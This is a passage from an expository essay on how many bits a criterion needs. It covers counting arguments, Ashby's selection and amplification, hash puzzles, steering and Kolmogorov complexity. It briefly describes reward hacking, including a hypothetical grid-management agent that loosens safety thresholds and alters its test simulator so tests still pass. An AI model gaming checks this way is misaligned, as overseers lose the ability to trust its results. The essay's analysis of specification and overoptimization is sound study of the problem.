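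Jukna's version of the proof describes a circuit by listing the type (and, or, not) and inputs of each of its t gates. Such circuits can produce at most tᵗ · e^(2t+4n) different behaviours. Take n = 22, which gives enough input combinations to number all the squad's arrangements, and let t be 2ⁿ/n, or about 190,650 gates. The formula then gives fewer than 2^3,900,000 behaviours out of a possible 2^4,194,304, so nearly all behaviours need a larger circuit. Lecture notes by Beame and Sabharwal (2004) present Shannon's result alongside Lupanov's theorem that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for any behaviour. Almost every criterion therefore needs nearly as many gates as the most complex one, at least when n is large.

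### Allowing for errors

The author may not need every verdict to be right. Suppose they will accept a criterion that gives the wrong verdict on up to a share δ of outcomes, where δ is at most one half. Each text then serves for every criterion that differs from the one it specifies on at most a share δ of outcomes, and we need to count those criteria.

Imagine changing each verdict of the text's criterion with probability δ, independently of the others. A particular criterion that differs from it on i outcomes comes up with probability δⁱ(1 − δ)^(N−i). Among the criteria within the permitted distance, this probability is lowest for those at the edge, where i = δN. There it equals 2^(−H(δ)N), where H is the entropy of a verdict, as before:

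H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

The criteria within the permitted distance form a Hamming ball. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is at least 2^(−H(δ)N), so the ball contains at most 2^(H(δ)N) criteria. To cover all 2ᴺ criteria with such balls, the author needs at least 2^((1−H(δ))N) texts, and so about (1 − H(δ))N bits.

For an error of 10%, H is 0.469, and 0.531 × 3,628,800 is about 1.93 million bits. The author can't do much better by allowing errors more cleverly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that balls can cover the whole space with so little overlap that this many bits are enough, plus an extra amount that grows only with the logarithm of N.

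| Share of verdicts that may be wrong | Bits needed to come that close to every criterion |
|---|---|
| None | 3,628,800 |
| 1% | 3.34 million |
| 10% | 1.93 million |
| 25% | 685,000 |
| 40% | 105,000 |
| 49% | 1,050 |
| 50% | 1 |

The last row needs only one bit because either "pass everything" or "fail everything" gives the right verdict on at least half of the outcomes. Half a page of text hardly improves on that. For all but about one criterion in 2^1,400, every text of up to 1,000 characters gets more than 47% of the verdicts wrong.

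### From almost every criterion to the one somebody wants

The counting argument does not identify any particular criterion that lacks a short text. Knowing that nearly everything in a set is complicated can be very little help in deciding whether a given member is. For example, most functions of n inputs need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates, but Jukna wrote in 2012 that researchers still could not prove, for the particular functions they studied, that the number of gates must grow faster than linearly in n.

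The obvious objection to the counting argument is that nobody chooses an acceptable set at random. If an officer cares only about who stands at the two ends of the rank, there are 90 cases to decide, so 90 bits are enough for any such rule. If a rule depends only on how many of 22 conditions hold, it is one of 2²³ rules, so 23 bits are enough. In general, an author who might want any of M criteria needs about log₂ M bits, and the counting argument arrives at millions of bits by setting M at 2ᴺ.

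Ashby gives some reason to expect a smaller M. He describes the world around us as "extremely rich in constraints", most of which we take for granted. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but when they are joined in a chair they can move in only 6, like any single object. He says that a regulator facing a very large system may start with far too high an estimate of the variety in the disturbances, because the estimate treats things that vary together as independent. Finding the constraint can make an otherwise impossible task of regulation possible.

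But these constraints limit what happens, and the objection depends on a limit to what people want. Limiting what happens can help the author by reducing N. If the squad can form only 1,000 of its arrangements, the verdicts on the rest don't matter, and 1,000 bits will express any criterion. The officer's verdicts on those 1,000 could still lack a pattern. Even a perfectly orderly world could contain somebody with very irregular wishes, so the claim that the criteria people want are simple needs separate support.

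There is some reason to think that an officer's criterion has a short specification. Twenty men can stand in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and no officer remembers a separate verdict for each, so whatever produces the verdicts must be much smaller than a list of them. This rules out most criteria on a large outcome space. The specification should therefore need far fewer than 10¹⁸ bits, but it may still not fit on a page, because the officer's verdicts may draw on a lifetime of experience that the sergeant does not share.

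### Settling for part of the acceptable set

The calculation so far is also too strict, because it requires a text to reproduce the acceptable set, or nearly so. An adequate criterion may reject most of that set, as the semaphore observer's rule did. If the officer numbers the arrangements and orders the squad to form one of them, the order takes 21.8 bits. The order is adequate as long as that arrangement is reachable and acceptable, however irregular the rest of the acceptable set may be.

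Fewer bits are often enough. Suppose that one arrangement in a thousand is acceptable, that the acceptable ones follow no pattern, and that the officer and the sergeant have the same list of all the arrangements in random order, printed before anyone knew which were acceptable. The officer sends the position of the first acceptable arrangement on the list. Ten bits can number the first 1,024 entries, which include an acceptable one 64% of the time. Twelve bits can number the first 4,096, which include one 98% of the time. The coin-tossed criterion passes about half of all arrangements, so three bits, which can number the first eight entries, fail only once in 256 times.

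A text that passes one arrangement serves every acceptable set that contains that arrangement, which in this case is one set in a thousand. Serving most of the sets therefore takes about a thousand texts, and distinguishing that many texts takes about 10 bits.

The 10 bits measure only the message. Before sending it, the officer has to find an acceptable arrangement. Without a pattern to guide the search, that means judging about a thousand of them. An overseer may not be able to do that, and often issues a criterion for this reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a designer who wants to reward an AI system for curing cancer but doesn't know how to cure it. The designer can't point to a good outcome, so they have to describe what would make one good.

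Naming one outcome also fails if the squad cannot produce it. To allow for this, or to leave the sergeant some choice, an officer needs a criterion that passes several arrangements. If each arrangement is acceptable with probability s, independently of the others, a text that passes m of them is safe for only a share sᵐ of the possible acceptable sets. Covering most of those sets needs a text of about m log₂(1/s) bits. If s is one in a thousand, passing 100 arrangements needs about 1,000 bits.

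Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a designer sends information about which outcomes are valuable, and an agent that knows its environment then pursues whatever scores best according to that information. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s and reachable with probability a, all independently. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with probability v, where v is greater than s, the designer's message must carry at least

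(1/a) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits

The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be reachable, and would have to go through 1/a safe outcomes, on average, to find one that is reachable. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and one in a hundred is reachable, a success rate of 90% takes at least 850 bits.

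They think the figure would be prohibitively large for a real AI system. They consider an agent that maintains a company's software, and count the entire future record of requests, data and logs as one outcome. Specifying one record might take terabytes, and they suggest that the designer would need millions or billions of them.

This estimate depends on the premise that the outcomes' values are independent of one another, as they are under the coin-tossed criterion. Marklund and colleagues recognize this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known cells and all outcomes in a cell have the same value. The bound keeps its form, but a is now the probability of being able to reach the cell. They argue that this would help little, on the assumption that the outcomes in a cell are either all reachable or all unreachable.

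That assumption is hard to accept for most goals. A squad that can't form one particular arrangement with Smith to the left of Jones can probably form another of the 1.8 million such arrangements. The software agent can't bring about one exact record of the future, because it doesn't control what people ask for, but it may well be able to bring about some record in which the software works. If cells are much easier to reach than their members, 1/a could be close to 1. The theorems are sound, but the figure of millions of terabytes depends on an outcome space in which very little generalizes.

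### When a search looks for the errors

A low average error rate over all arrangements does not show that a criterion is adequate, because the average combines two kinds of error. A criterion that gives the wrong verdict on one arrangement in 100,000 makes 36 errors. It may still be adequate if all 36 are acceptable arrangements that it wrongly fails, but it is inadequate if it wrongly passes even one arrangement that the squad can reach.

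An average is also a poor guide to how often a wrong pass will happen, because it gives every arrangement equal weight and a squad may not. Suppose the sergeant has the men fall in at random n times and keeps the attempt that scores best. He can keep an arrangement only if it turned up in one of the n attempts, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its chance of turning up in a single attempt. The overall chance of ending with an error is therefore at most n times the error rate. With 100 attempts, that limit is one in a thousand, but with 100,000 it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

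*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system can produce three outputs, and a graded score mixes their true acceptability with an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often it occurs without optimization | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use, the score correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88). But a system that maximizes the score will produce output 3 every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

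The same thing happens in experiments. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the best of many candidate answers. When a learned model checked the candidates, its scores were inflated, and true quality peaked at around 512 candidates before falling to 0.10 by 2,048. When a sound checker tested the candidates by running them, quality kept rising and reached 0.83. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures to strong optimization moving towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator is least reliable.

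According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result of a strong search depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error. If they are more common in the goal, the highest scores still tend to go to good outcomes. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

With a pass-or-fail criterion, all passing outcomes score the same, so the choice among them depends on something else, such as cost or convenience. Errors in the criterion matter most when the outcomes it wrongly passes are easy to achieve. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that manages an electricity grid and must reduce the number of outages while passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer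 could forbid both changes once somebody had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such possibility in advance.

They also prove that a limited search can make a short message useful. However few bits the designer can send, some combination of message and search strength does better than a policy chosen with no information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are actually better than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement, so the gain could be tiny.

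### Short texts that exclude nearly everything

The counting argument proves that, for any interpreter fixed in advance, short texts can specify only a tiny share of all criteria and can't closely approximate most of the rest. It doesn't establish whether a particular overseer's acceptable set, or a useful part of it, belongs to that share, because that depends on what the overseer wants and knows.

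The argument also doesn't limit how much a short text can exclude. It counts two criteria as different if they disagree about a single arrangement, regardless of how many arrangements each one passes. The strictest criteria need few bits. Only 3,628,800 criteria pass exactly one arrangement, so 22 bits can identify any of them. About 13,300 bits can identify any criterion that passes exactly 1,000. For criteria that pass exactly half, the figure is within 12 bits of the full 3,628,800. Jukna reports a similar pattern for circuits, where a function that accepts only a very few input combinations needs about 2n gates, compared with 2ⁿ/n for most functions.

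The typical criterion in the counting argument is therefore lenient but very hard to describe, like the coin-tossed book and unlike the height order.

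## Bits to choose a criterion and bits of selection it exerts

The counting argument limits authors by their bits of choice, the logarithm of the number of different criteria they could have issued. The strictness of the chosen criterion is a separate quantity, its bits of selection. If a share s of outcomes pass, then

bits of selection = log₂(1/s)

A criterion that passes one outcome in eight exerts 3 bits of selection, and one that passes everything exerts none. The share of outcomes that passes depends on how much weight each outcome gets, and this weighting is the baseline measure. For the squad, every arrangement had equal weight.

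The number of bits needed to choose a criterion and the number of bits of selection it exerts don't limit each other, even though they share a unit. An author who supplies 60 bits to choose a criterion can get more than 60 bits of selection from it.

### A puzzle of any severity

A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 binary digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a hash that looks unrelated. No publicly known method finds a text with a particular kind of hash much faster than trying one text after another.

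About one text in a million (2²⁰) satisfies the instruction "Find a text whose hash begins with 20 zeros," so the criterion exerts 20 bits of selection. Changing 20 to 40 reduces the share to about one in a trillion without lengthening the instruction. Each extra zero halves the share that passes, adding 1 bit of selection, but the instruction gets longer only when the number gains a digit. Choosing a number of zeros from 0 to 256 takes about 8 bits, and the resulting criterion can exert up to 256 bits of selection.

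The digital currency Bitcoin depends on a puzzle like this. A new block of transactions is valid only if its hash, read as a number, is below a target, which amounts to asking for a certain number of leading zeros. Bitcoin's software expresses the severity as a "difficulty", each unit of which stands for about 2³² tries on average. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the difficulty from 27 November 2026 as 145.09 trillion. The selection is therefore

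log₂(145.09 × 10¹²) + 32 = 47.0 + 32 = 79.0 bits

About one try in 6.2 × 10²³ succeeds.

The software reached that figure without a new rule, by resetting the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that a block arrives about every ten minutes. The last 2,016 blocks had taken 13 days instead of 14, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%, which adds 0.11 bits of selection. At the previous reset it had fallen by 9.13%, or 0.14 bits. At a difficulty of 1, the lowest allowed, the same rule would exert 32 bits.

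An example of the opposite case is the instruction "The hash must not be", followed by the 256 binary digits of a particular hash. The author must send 256 bits to identify one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, but the criterion excludes only about one text in 2²⁵⁶, so it exerts roughly 10⁻⁷⁷ bits of selection.

### Selection in stages

Ashby measures selection by how much it reduces variety, and selection can happen in stages. A driver choosing a car might first require that it cost less than £1,000, then that it seat five people, and so on until one car is left. If necessary, the driver can toss a coin at the end. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so after a 2-bit selection and a 3-bit selection, somebody or something must still supply at least 0.7 bits.

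One of his exercises concerns machines with three states, a, b and c. From each state the machine always moves to the same next state, which may be the state it is already in. Each state has three possible successors, so there are 27 such machines. The restriction "It must have no state of equilibrium" means that no state may lead to itself. Each state then has only two possible successors, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 machines, and the selection is log₂(27/8), or 1.75 bits. If all three states must instead be states of equilibrium, only one machine is left and the selection is 4.75 bits.

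Ashby also considers the first restriction as the number of states, n, grows. Each state has n − 1 permitted successors out of n, so the selection is n log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits. Under the rule that every state must be one of equilibrium, the selection is n log₂ n bits.

| Number of states | "No state of equilibrium" | "Every state is one of equilibrium" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 bits | 4.75 bits |
| 10 | 1.52 bits | 33 bits |
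| 100 | 1.45 bits | 664 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.44 bits | 9,966 bits |

The first column approaches log₂ e, or 1.443 bits, and the second grows without limit. The wording of both rules stays the same throughout.

According to Ashby, the whole selection cannot be more than the sum of the selections at each stage. This is true if we measure each stage on whatever the earlier stages left, but it can fail if we measure every criterion on the full set, because two criteria that each look lenient may be very strict together. "The card is red" exerts 1 bit on a full pack. "The card is black or the queen of hearts" passes 27 cards and so exerts 0.95 bits. Together they leave only the queen of hearts, a selection of 5.7 bits. If we instead measure the second criterion on the 26 red cards left by the first, it cuts them to one, which is 4.7 bits, and the two stages add up to 5.7.

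A large selection can also be quick if it is made in stages. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates as a choice of one from 10⁷³, or about 242 bits. Testing a million atoms a second would take on the order of 10⁵⁷ centuries. But if the searcher can ask which half of the universe contains the atom, and keep halving what remains at one question a second, the search takes just over four minutes. The Bitcoin puzzle needs only 79 bits, but it takes the world's miners about ten minutes at 10²¹ tries a second because nobody has a way to find out which half of the texts contains an answer.

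### Supplementation

The person who starts a selection doesn't have to finish it. A husband might rule out every car that costs £1,000 or more and leave the rest of the choice to his wife. If she narrows it to two models and tosses a coin, the coin supplies the last bit. Ashby calls this supplementation. A Roman general used it when he made most of his decisions himself and let the flight of the next flock of birds settle the rest. Ashby says the statistician Ronald Fisher was the first to use it deliberately in science, by letting chance complete the design of an experiment.

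The extra source need not itself be random, as long as it is unrelated to what is being studied. The digits of π would work for an agricultural experiment, since they are probably unrelated to differences between the plots. Yesterday's price of a gold share would work for a study of rats in a maze, but not for a study of the financial system.

Supplementation makes amplifiers possible. A crane driver only moves a control handle, while coal or oil supplies the power that lifts the load. The crane's designer knows that the machine creates no energy, but for the man on the quay, who only cares that the ships get loaded, the amplification is real. Ashby thinks both are right, and that regulation can be amplified in the same sense.

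In his first example, the voltage of someone's mains supply fluctuates hundreds of times a second, too fast to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue offers the owner a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Ordering the stabiliser is a choice of one from three, or 1.58 bits, and the stabiliser then keeps the voltage steady all year.

The manufacturer has obviously done most of the work in that example, so Ashby adds a more ordinary one. A water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, either up or down, which amounts to 36,500 corrections of 1 bit each in a year. If the owner can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat will make all those corrections, and Ashby counts this as an amplification of about 36 times. Similarly, twenty men who could never adjust the air in 2,000 rooms by hand may be able to keep 2,000 air-conditioners in order.

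This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because each stage satisfies the law separately. In the first stage, the owner supplies 1,000 bits to select one machine from those that might have resulted. In the second, the disturbances have a variety of 36,500 bits, and the thermostat counters them with 36,500 bits of moves. It gets the information for those moves from the water, so none of it has to pass through the owner. Under the law, an owner with a capacity of 1,000 bits a year could not make all the corrections personally, since at least 35,500 bits of variety would get through.

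The figure of 36 is a ratio of selection to choice, and it grows the longer the bath runs. After ten years the same thermostat has an amplification of 365. The extra corrections don't give the owner more influence over what the temperature will be, because they only cancel disturbances. To choose between two temperatures before every correction, the owner would have to supply another 36,500 bits a year, just as the controller C in the earlier game needed a separate channel for its targets.

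At the end of his book, Ashby suggests amplifying intelligence in this way too, since solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, describes such an amplifier as two connected systems. One generates possible courses of action, and the other selects among them using a criterion from outside, until one satisfies it. The designer does not need to know all the alternatives. A computer given its programmer's list of every good chess move plays no better than the programmer, but one that works out and compares moves itself may play better.

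### The default chance of doing as well

Bits of selection measure a criterion. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses a similar calculation to measure whatever brings an outcome about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, starts with a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a measure over them. The optimization power behind an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

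For example, someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of selection. With a pass-or-fail criterion, every outcome that passes gets the criterion's bits of selection and every outcome that fails gets zero. The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another, but this doesn't matter when the criterion is pass-or-fail.

Yudkowsky interprets the figure as how surprising such a good outcome would be if nothing were optimizing for it. The surprise depends on what one takes for granted. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, could regard it as an optimization they had performed once, while the program performed a separate optimization in every game. The thermostat's 1,000 and 36,500 bits differ in the same way.

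*Measuring Optimization Power* allows the measure to be a simple count of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects to the original measure of optimization with an example of two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other provides a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization under that measure. The commenter adds that a taco is much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

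The two buttons are less troubling if we state the baseline. If the alternative was pressing a button at random, choosing the better one is 1 bit of selection. If the alternative was every possible arrangement of the world, the figure is far larger, but whoever installed the button did most of the selecting. Likewise, the owner's order from the catalogue contributes 1.58 bits, and the manufacturer had already contributed the rest. There may be no single correct default distribution, but people don't need one as long as they state which they are using.

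### A limit on what a message can bring about

An optimizer may make some outcomes more likely without making any of them certain. The KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) extends the measure to such cases. Let Q be the baseline distribution over outcomes, and P the distribution with the optimizer at work. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose P is Q restricted to the outcomes that pass. Each passing outcome is then 1/s times as likely as under Q, so the divergence is log₂(1/s), which equals the bits of selection. No other distribution that guarantees a pass has a smaller divergence from Q.

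Now suppose that an operator sends a message, which affects something nearby, M, which in turn affects something further away, M′. We compare two cases that differ only in how the operator chooses the message. A theorem, which is a form of what information theorists call the data-processing inequality, states that the divergence between the two cases cannot be greater at M′ than at M. To prove it, we write the divergence for the pair in two ways:

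D(M, M′) = D(M) + D(M′|M) = D(M′) + D(M|M′)

M affects M′ in the same way in both cases, so D(M′|M) is zero. A divergence is never negative, so D(M|M′) is at least zero and D(M) ≥ D(M′). The same argument applies to every later link in the chain and to the link from the message to M.

If the operator sends 20 binary digits and the baseline is random tapping, sending one particular message diverges from the baseline by 20 bits. The operator therefore cannot guarantee any event, however distant, that random tapping would cause less than once in 2²⁰ attempts. This is also clear without the theorem, because random tapping produces the same message once in 2²⁰ attempts, and the same consequences follow.

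This limit holds even if a few lines of code, sent to a distant computer, start a powerful AI system that rearranges the whole world. Random tapping would occasionally produce the same code, with the same consequences. If the code is 1,000 bits long, the default probability of the rearranged world is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so that outcome reflects at most 1,000 bits of optimization. The code also doesn't let its sender choose the AI system's target. Choosing among a million targets would take about 20 more bits.

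Much of this dispute comes from using different baselines. If every arrangement of the world's matter were equally likely, the rearranged world would represent vastly more than 1,000 bits of selection. But that baseline contains no computer to run the code, so it differs from the real case in more than the message, and the theorem does not apply.

If a coin toss decided each of the thermostat's 36,500 corrections, all of them would be right with a probability of 2⁻³⁶⁵⁰⁰. If the owner instead sent 1,000 random bits to a workshop that builds whatever the bits specify, the workshop would have a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of building a thermostat that gets all 36,500 right. Ashby's amplification of 36 therefore comes from comparing a baseline without the workshop to one with it.

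The choice of baseline can also make the theorem useless. Suppose the operator would certainly have sent nothing without the optimizer. Any message then has a default probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem puts no limit on what the message could do.

### Steering

A large divergence shows that something unlikely happened, but not that it depended on what the author wanted. One way to measure that dependence is to assign the goal at random and see how much the outcome reveals about it. Let G be the goal and Y the outcome. The information that the outcome carries about the goal is

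I(G;Y) = H(G) − H(G|Y)

We can call I(G;Y) the bits of steering. They cannot exceed H(G), the prior uncertainty about the goal, because H(G|Y) cannot be negative. When the goals are equally likely and each has its own criterion, H(G) equals the author's bits of choice.

Suppose an author has a machine that searches for a text whose hash begins with a particular 80-digit pattern. Four buttons set the pattern to all zeros, all ones, 0101…, or 1010…. One text in 2⁸⁰ meets each criterion, and the machine always finds one. Anyone can tell from the hash which button the author pressed, so the author has 2 bits of steering, although the criterion exerts 80 bits of selection.

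| What would have happened otherwise | Divergence when the author presses "zeros" |
|---|---|
| Somebody types a text at random | 80 bits |
| Somebody presses one of the four buttons at random | 2 bits |
| Somebody else presses "zeros" | 0 bits |

So steering is also a divergence, with a random choice of goal as its baseline. For any other fixed baseline Q,

average divergence from Q = I(G;Y) + D(P(Y)‖Q)

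where P(Y) is the distribution of outcomes when the goal is random. For the machine, this is 80 = 2 + 78. The 78 bits are the selection that takes place whichever button anyone presses, which comes from the machine and its search. They are a measure of supplementation.

The last term in the equation is never negative, so steering cannot exceed the average divergence either. Steering is therefore at most the smaller of the bits of choice and the bits of selection, though these two quantities don't limit each other.

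If a fault makes all four buttons search for zeros, the selection is still 80 bits but the steering is zero. If the labels on two buttons are swapped, the steering is still 2 bits, because each button leads to a different result, but an author who wants zeros may get ones. Steering measures whether the outcome depends on the goal, and the outcome may depend on it in the wrong way.

### What an observation can add

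A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and another downstairs, and it is on when the two are in different positions. Someone downstairs can see neither the lamp nor the upper switch, which is equally likely to be up or down. Whatever this person does, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so they have no steering. If they learn the position of the upper switch, which is 1 bit of information, they can choose whether the lamp is on, which is 1 bit of steering. This suggests the conjecture that observing n bits can add at most n bits of steering.

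The conjecture is false. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits but is protected by a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a message along with a guess at the password. The channel outputs the message if the guess is right and only zeros otherwise. A sender who doesn't know the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so the steering is about a billionth of a bit. Observing the password, which is only 50 bits, raises the steering to a million bits.

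The password contains none of those million bits, which have to come from the sender's goal. A sender with only four possible goals would go from almost no steering to 2 bits of steering.

A related limit does hold for the reduction of uncertainty. *Proof Explained* goes through a theorem of Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about a policy that takes an action A, possibly after observing something about the state of its environment, X, and leaves the environment in a new state X′. The theorem is

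H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest fall in uncertainty that any fixed action could produce from any starting distribution. The entropy form of Ashby's law can be rewritten in much the same way, as H(D) − H(E) ≤ I(D;R), because H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the regulator's move carries about the disturbance. It has no B because, when no outcome repeats within a column, a fixed move leaves all the uncertainty in place. In such a table, each bit of information about the disturbance removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty from the outcome.

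Suppose the channel leads to a store of a million random binary digits, and the right password lets somebody set them all to zero. Someone who knows the 50-bit password can therefore remove a million bits of uncertainty. The theorem still holds because B is also a million bits, since B covers every starting distribution, including one in which a fixed action is certain to guess the password.

### Singling out one outcome

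Many different texts satisfy the hash puzzles. When a criterion passes only one outcome, that outcome's complexity also constrains the criterion's length.

In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed studying an object x through the sets that contain it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define his structure function as

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

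S is the finite set of outcomes that pass a criterion, |S| is the number of outcomes in it, and K(S) is the length in bits of the shortest program that lists them all. The structure function h_x(α) is the smallest value of log₂ |S| for any criterion that passes x and has a K(S) of at most α bits. With N equally weighted outcomes, such a criterion can exert at most log₂ N − h_x(α) bits of selection.

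Criteria usually come as tests rather than lists of the outcomes that pass. A program can produce the list by applying the test to every outcome in a known, finite space. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but running time doesn't affect K, which measures only program length.

Anyone with a criterion can describe an outcome that passes it in two parts: first the criterion, then the outcome's position in the list of those that pass. The position takes about log₂|S| bits, so

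K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c

If x is the only outcome that passes, log₂|S| is zero, so K(x) is at most K(S) + c. A k-bit criterion can therefore single out an outcome only if that outcome has a description of about k bits. The converse also holds, because a description of x plus a few more bits is enough to specify "pass only x".

For criteria that pass more than one outcome, we can rearrange the inequality:

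log₂ N − log₂|S| ≤ K(S) + (log₂ N − K(x)) + c

The left side is the selection. The term in brackets is how far the outcome x is from being patternless. If a criterion exerts many more bits of selection than its own length, every outcome that passes it must have enough regularity to make up the difference.

The structure function can differ greatly between versions of Ashby's penny stamp, which has 15,000 dots and 49,800 bits. For a stamp that is all one shade of grey, the function drops to zero almost at once, because a very short criterion is enough to single out that stamp. For a stamp of random dots, it falls by only 1 bit for every bit of criterion, so an author with 10,000 bits can exert about 10,000 bits of selection, which still leaves about 2³⁹⁸⁰⁰ stamps.

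Most pictures are somewhere between the two. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a channel too small for the whole picture. The sender can say that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The first bits of a criterion for rain, which might give the slant and thickness of the streaks, exclude nearly all patterns of dots, so they exert many more bits of selection than it takes to write them. After that, the author can only specify the positions of individual drops, and each further bit adds just 1 bit of selection. The criterion's length at that point measures what Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the meaningful information in the picture, and they treat the rest as noise. They also prove that the structure function can have almost any shape within broad limits, so the length of a picture's full description does not determine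 how much of that description is noise.

The inequality also applies to the hash puzzle, where the regularity is much harder to see. Suppose the texts are strings of 640 binary digits, the size of the header that Bitcoin's miners hash. About 2⁵⁶¹ of them have a hash that begins with 79 zeros. On a computer with the hash function built in, we can describe any of these strings by stating the puzzle and giving the string's position in the list of solutions. The position takes about 561 bits. The string looks random, and no ordinary compression program would shorten it, but its shortest description is nearly 79 bits shorter than a patternless string's, not counting the bits needed to state the puzzle.

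An author can even single out one solution by asking for "the first 640-digit string, in numerical order, whose hash begins with 79 zeros". This criterion is about a hundred letters and digits long but exerts 640 bits of selection, and it also serves as a short description of the string. Someone would have to compute about 6 × 10²³ hashes to write the string down.

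## The effort of applying a criterion correctly

A computer can check that a 640-digit string has a hash beginning with 79 zeros by computing one hash. Requiring the string to also be the first such string in numerical order makes the criterion only a few words longer, but the computer then has to try every earlier string as well.

### Three costs of a verdict

The effort of applying a criterion has at least three parts: the time needed to compute a verdict, the information about the outcome that the checker must take in, and the rate of mistaken verdicts.

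Time depends on the outcome as well as the criterion. A sergeant who checks the height order by comparing neighbours from the left needs nine comparisons to pass the correct rank, but he can stop at the first wrong pair, so a random rank takes him 1.7 comparisons on average. *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2023) mentions a banking regulation that exempts small banks from most of its rules, so applying it to a small bank takes much less work than applying it to a large one. Anyone who reports a single figure for time therefore has to say whether it is an average or a worst case.

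The information a checker needs can be far less than the variety of the outcomes. To apply the order "no enemy division may cross the river", the general needs 1 bit about each of the ten divisions, although their manoeuvres have a variety of ten million bits. The ten signallers can easily bring him those 10 bits. Criteria with similar partitions can also require different amounts of information. "Smith stands left of Jones" and the coin-tossed book each pass about half of all ranks, but a checker needs only 1 bit about the rank to apply the first and nearly all 21.8 bits to apply the second.

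Mistakes reduce how strictly a criterion selects. Suppose the sergeant gives the wrong verdict on 1% of ranks, at random. About 36,000 wrong ranks then pass the height order along with the right one. In general, if a share s of outcomes ought to pass and the checker errs at a rate e of at most one half, then

share that passes = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + s(1 − 2e) ≥ e

The selection is therefore at most log₂(1/e) bits, however strict the wording. For the sergeant, it falls from 21.8 bits to 6.6.

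More checking can restore it. If four sergeants each err 1% of the time, independently, and a rank must satisfy all of them, the expected number of wrong ranks that pass is 3,628,799 × 0.01⁴, or about 0.04. The right rank still passes 96% of the time. But the extra checks don't help if all four sergeants misread "left" in the same way.

### Short and undecidable, long and easy

No computer can apply the criterion "This program halts" correctly to every program. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "doesn't halt". H's answer for D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

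Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. An overseer who needs a program that halts can instead ask for one that halts within a million steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long. The new criterion rejects programs that take longer to halt, but it never passes one that runs forever.

The coin-tossed book is the opposite case. It is very long, but applying it only means finding the right entry.

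| Criterion | Length | Selection | Work to confirm a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hash begins with 79 zeros" | one line | 79 bits | one hash |
| "The first string whose hash begins with 79 zeros" | one line | 640 bits | about 6 × 10²³ hashes |
| Height order | one line | 21.8 bits | nine comparisons |
| Coin-tossed book | 3.6 million bits | about 1 bit | one look-up |
| "This program halts" | one line | depends on how programs are weighted | running the program, with no limit known in advance |

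### Adding time to length

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that a very short program isn't very practical if it runs for a million years before giving an answer. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, therefore adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

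Kt(x) = min { length of p + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p) prints x in at most t steps }

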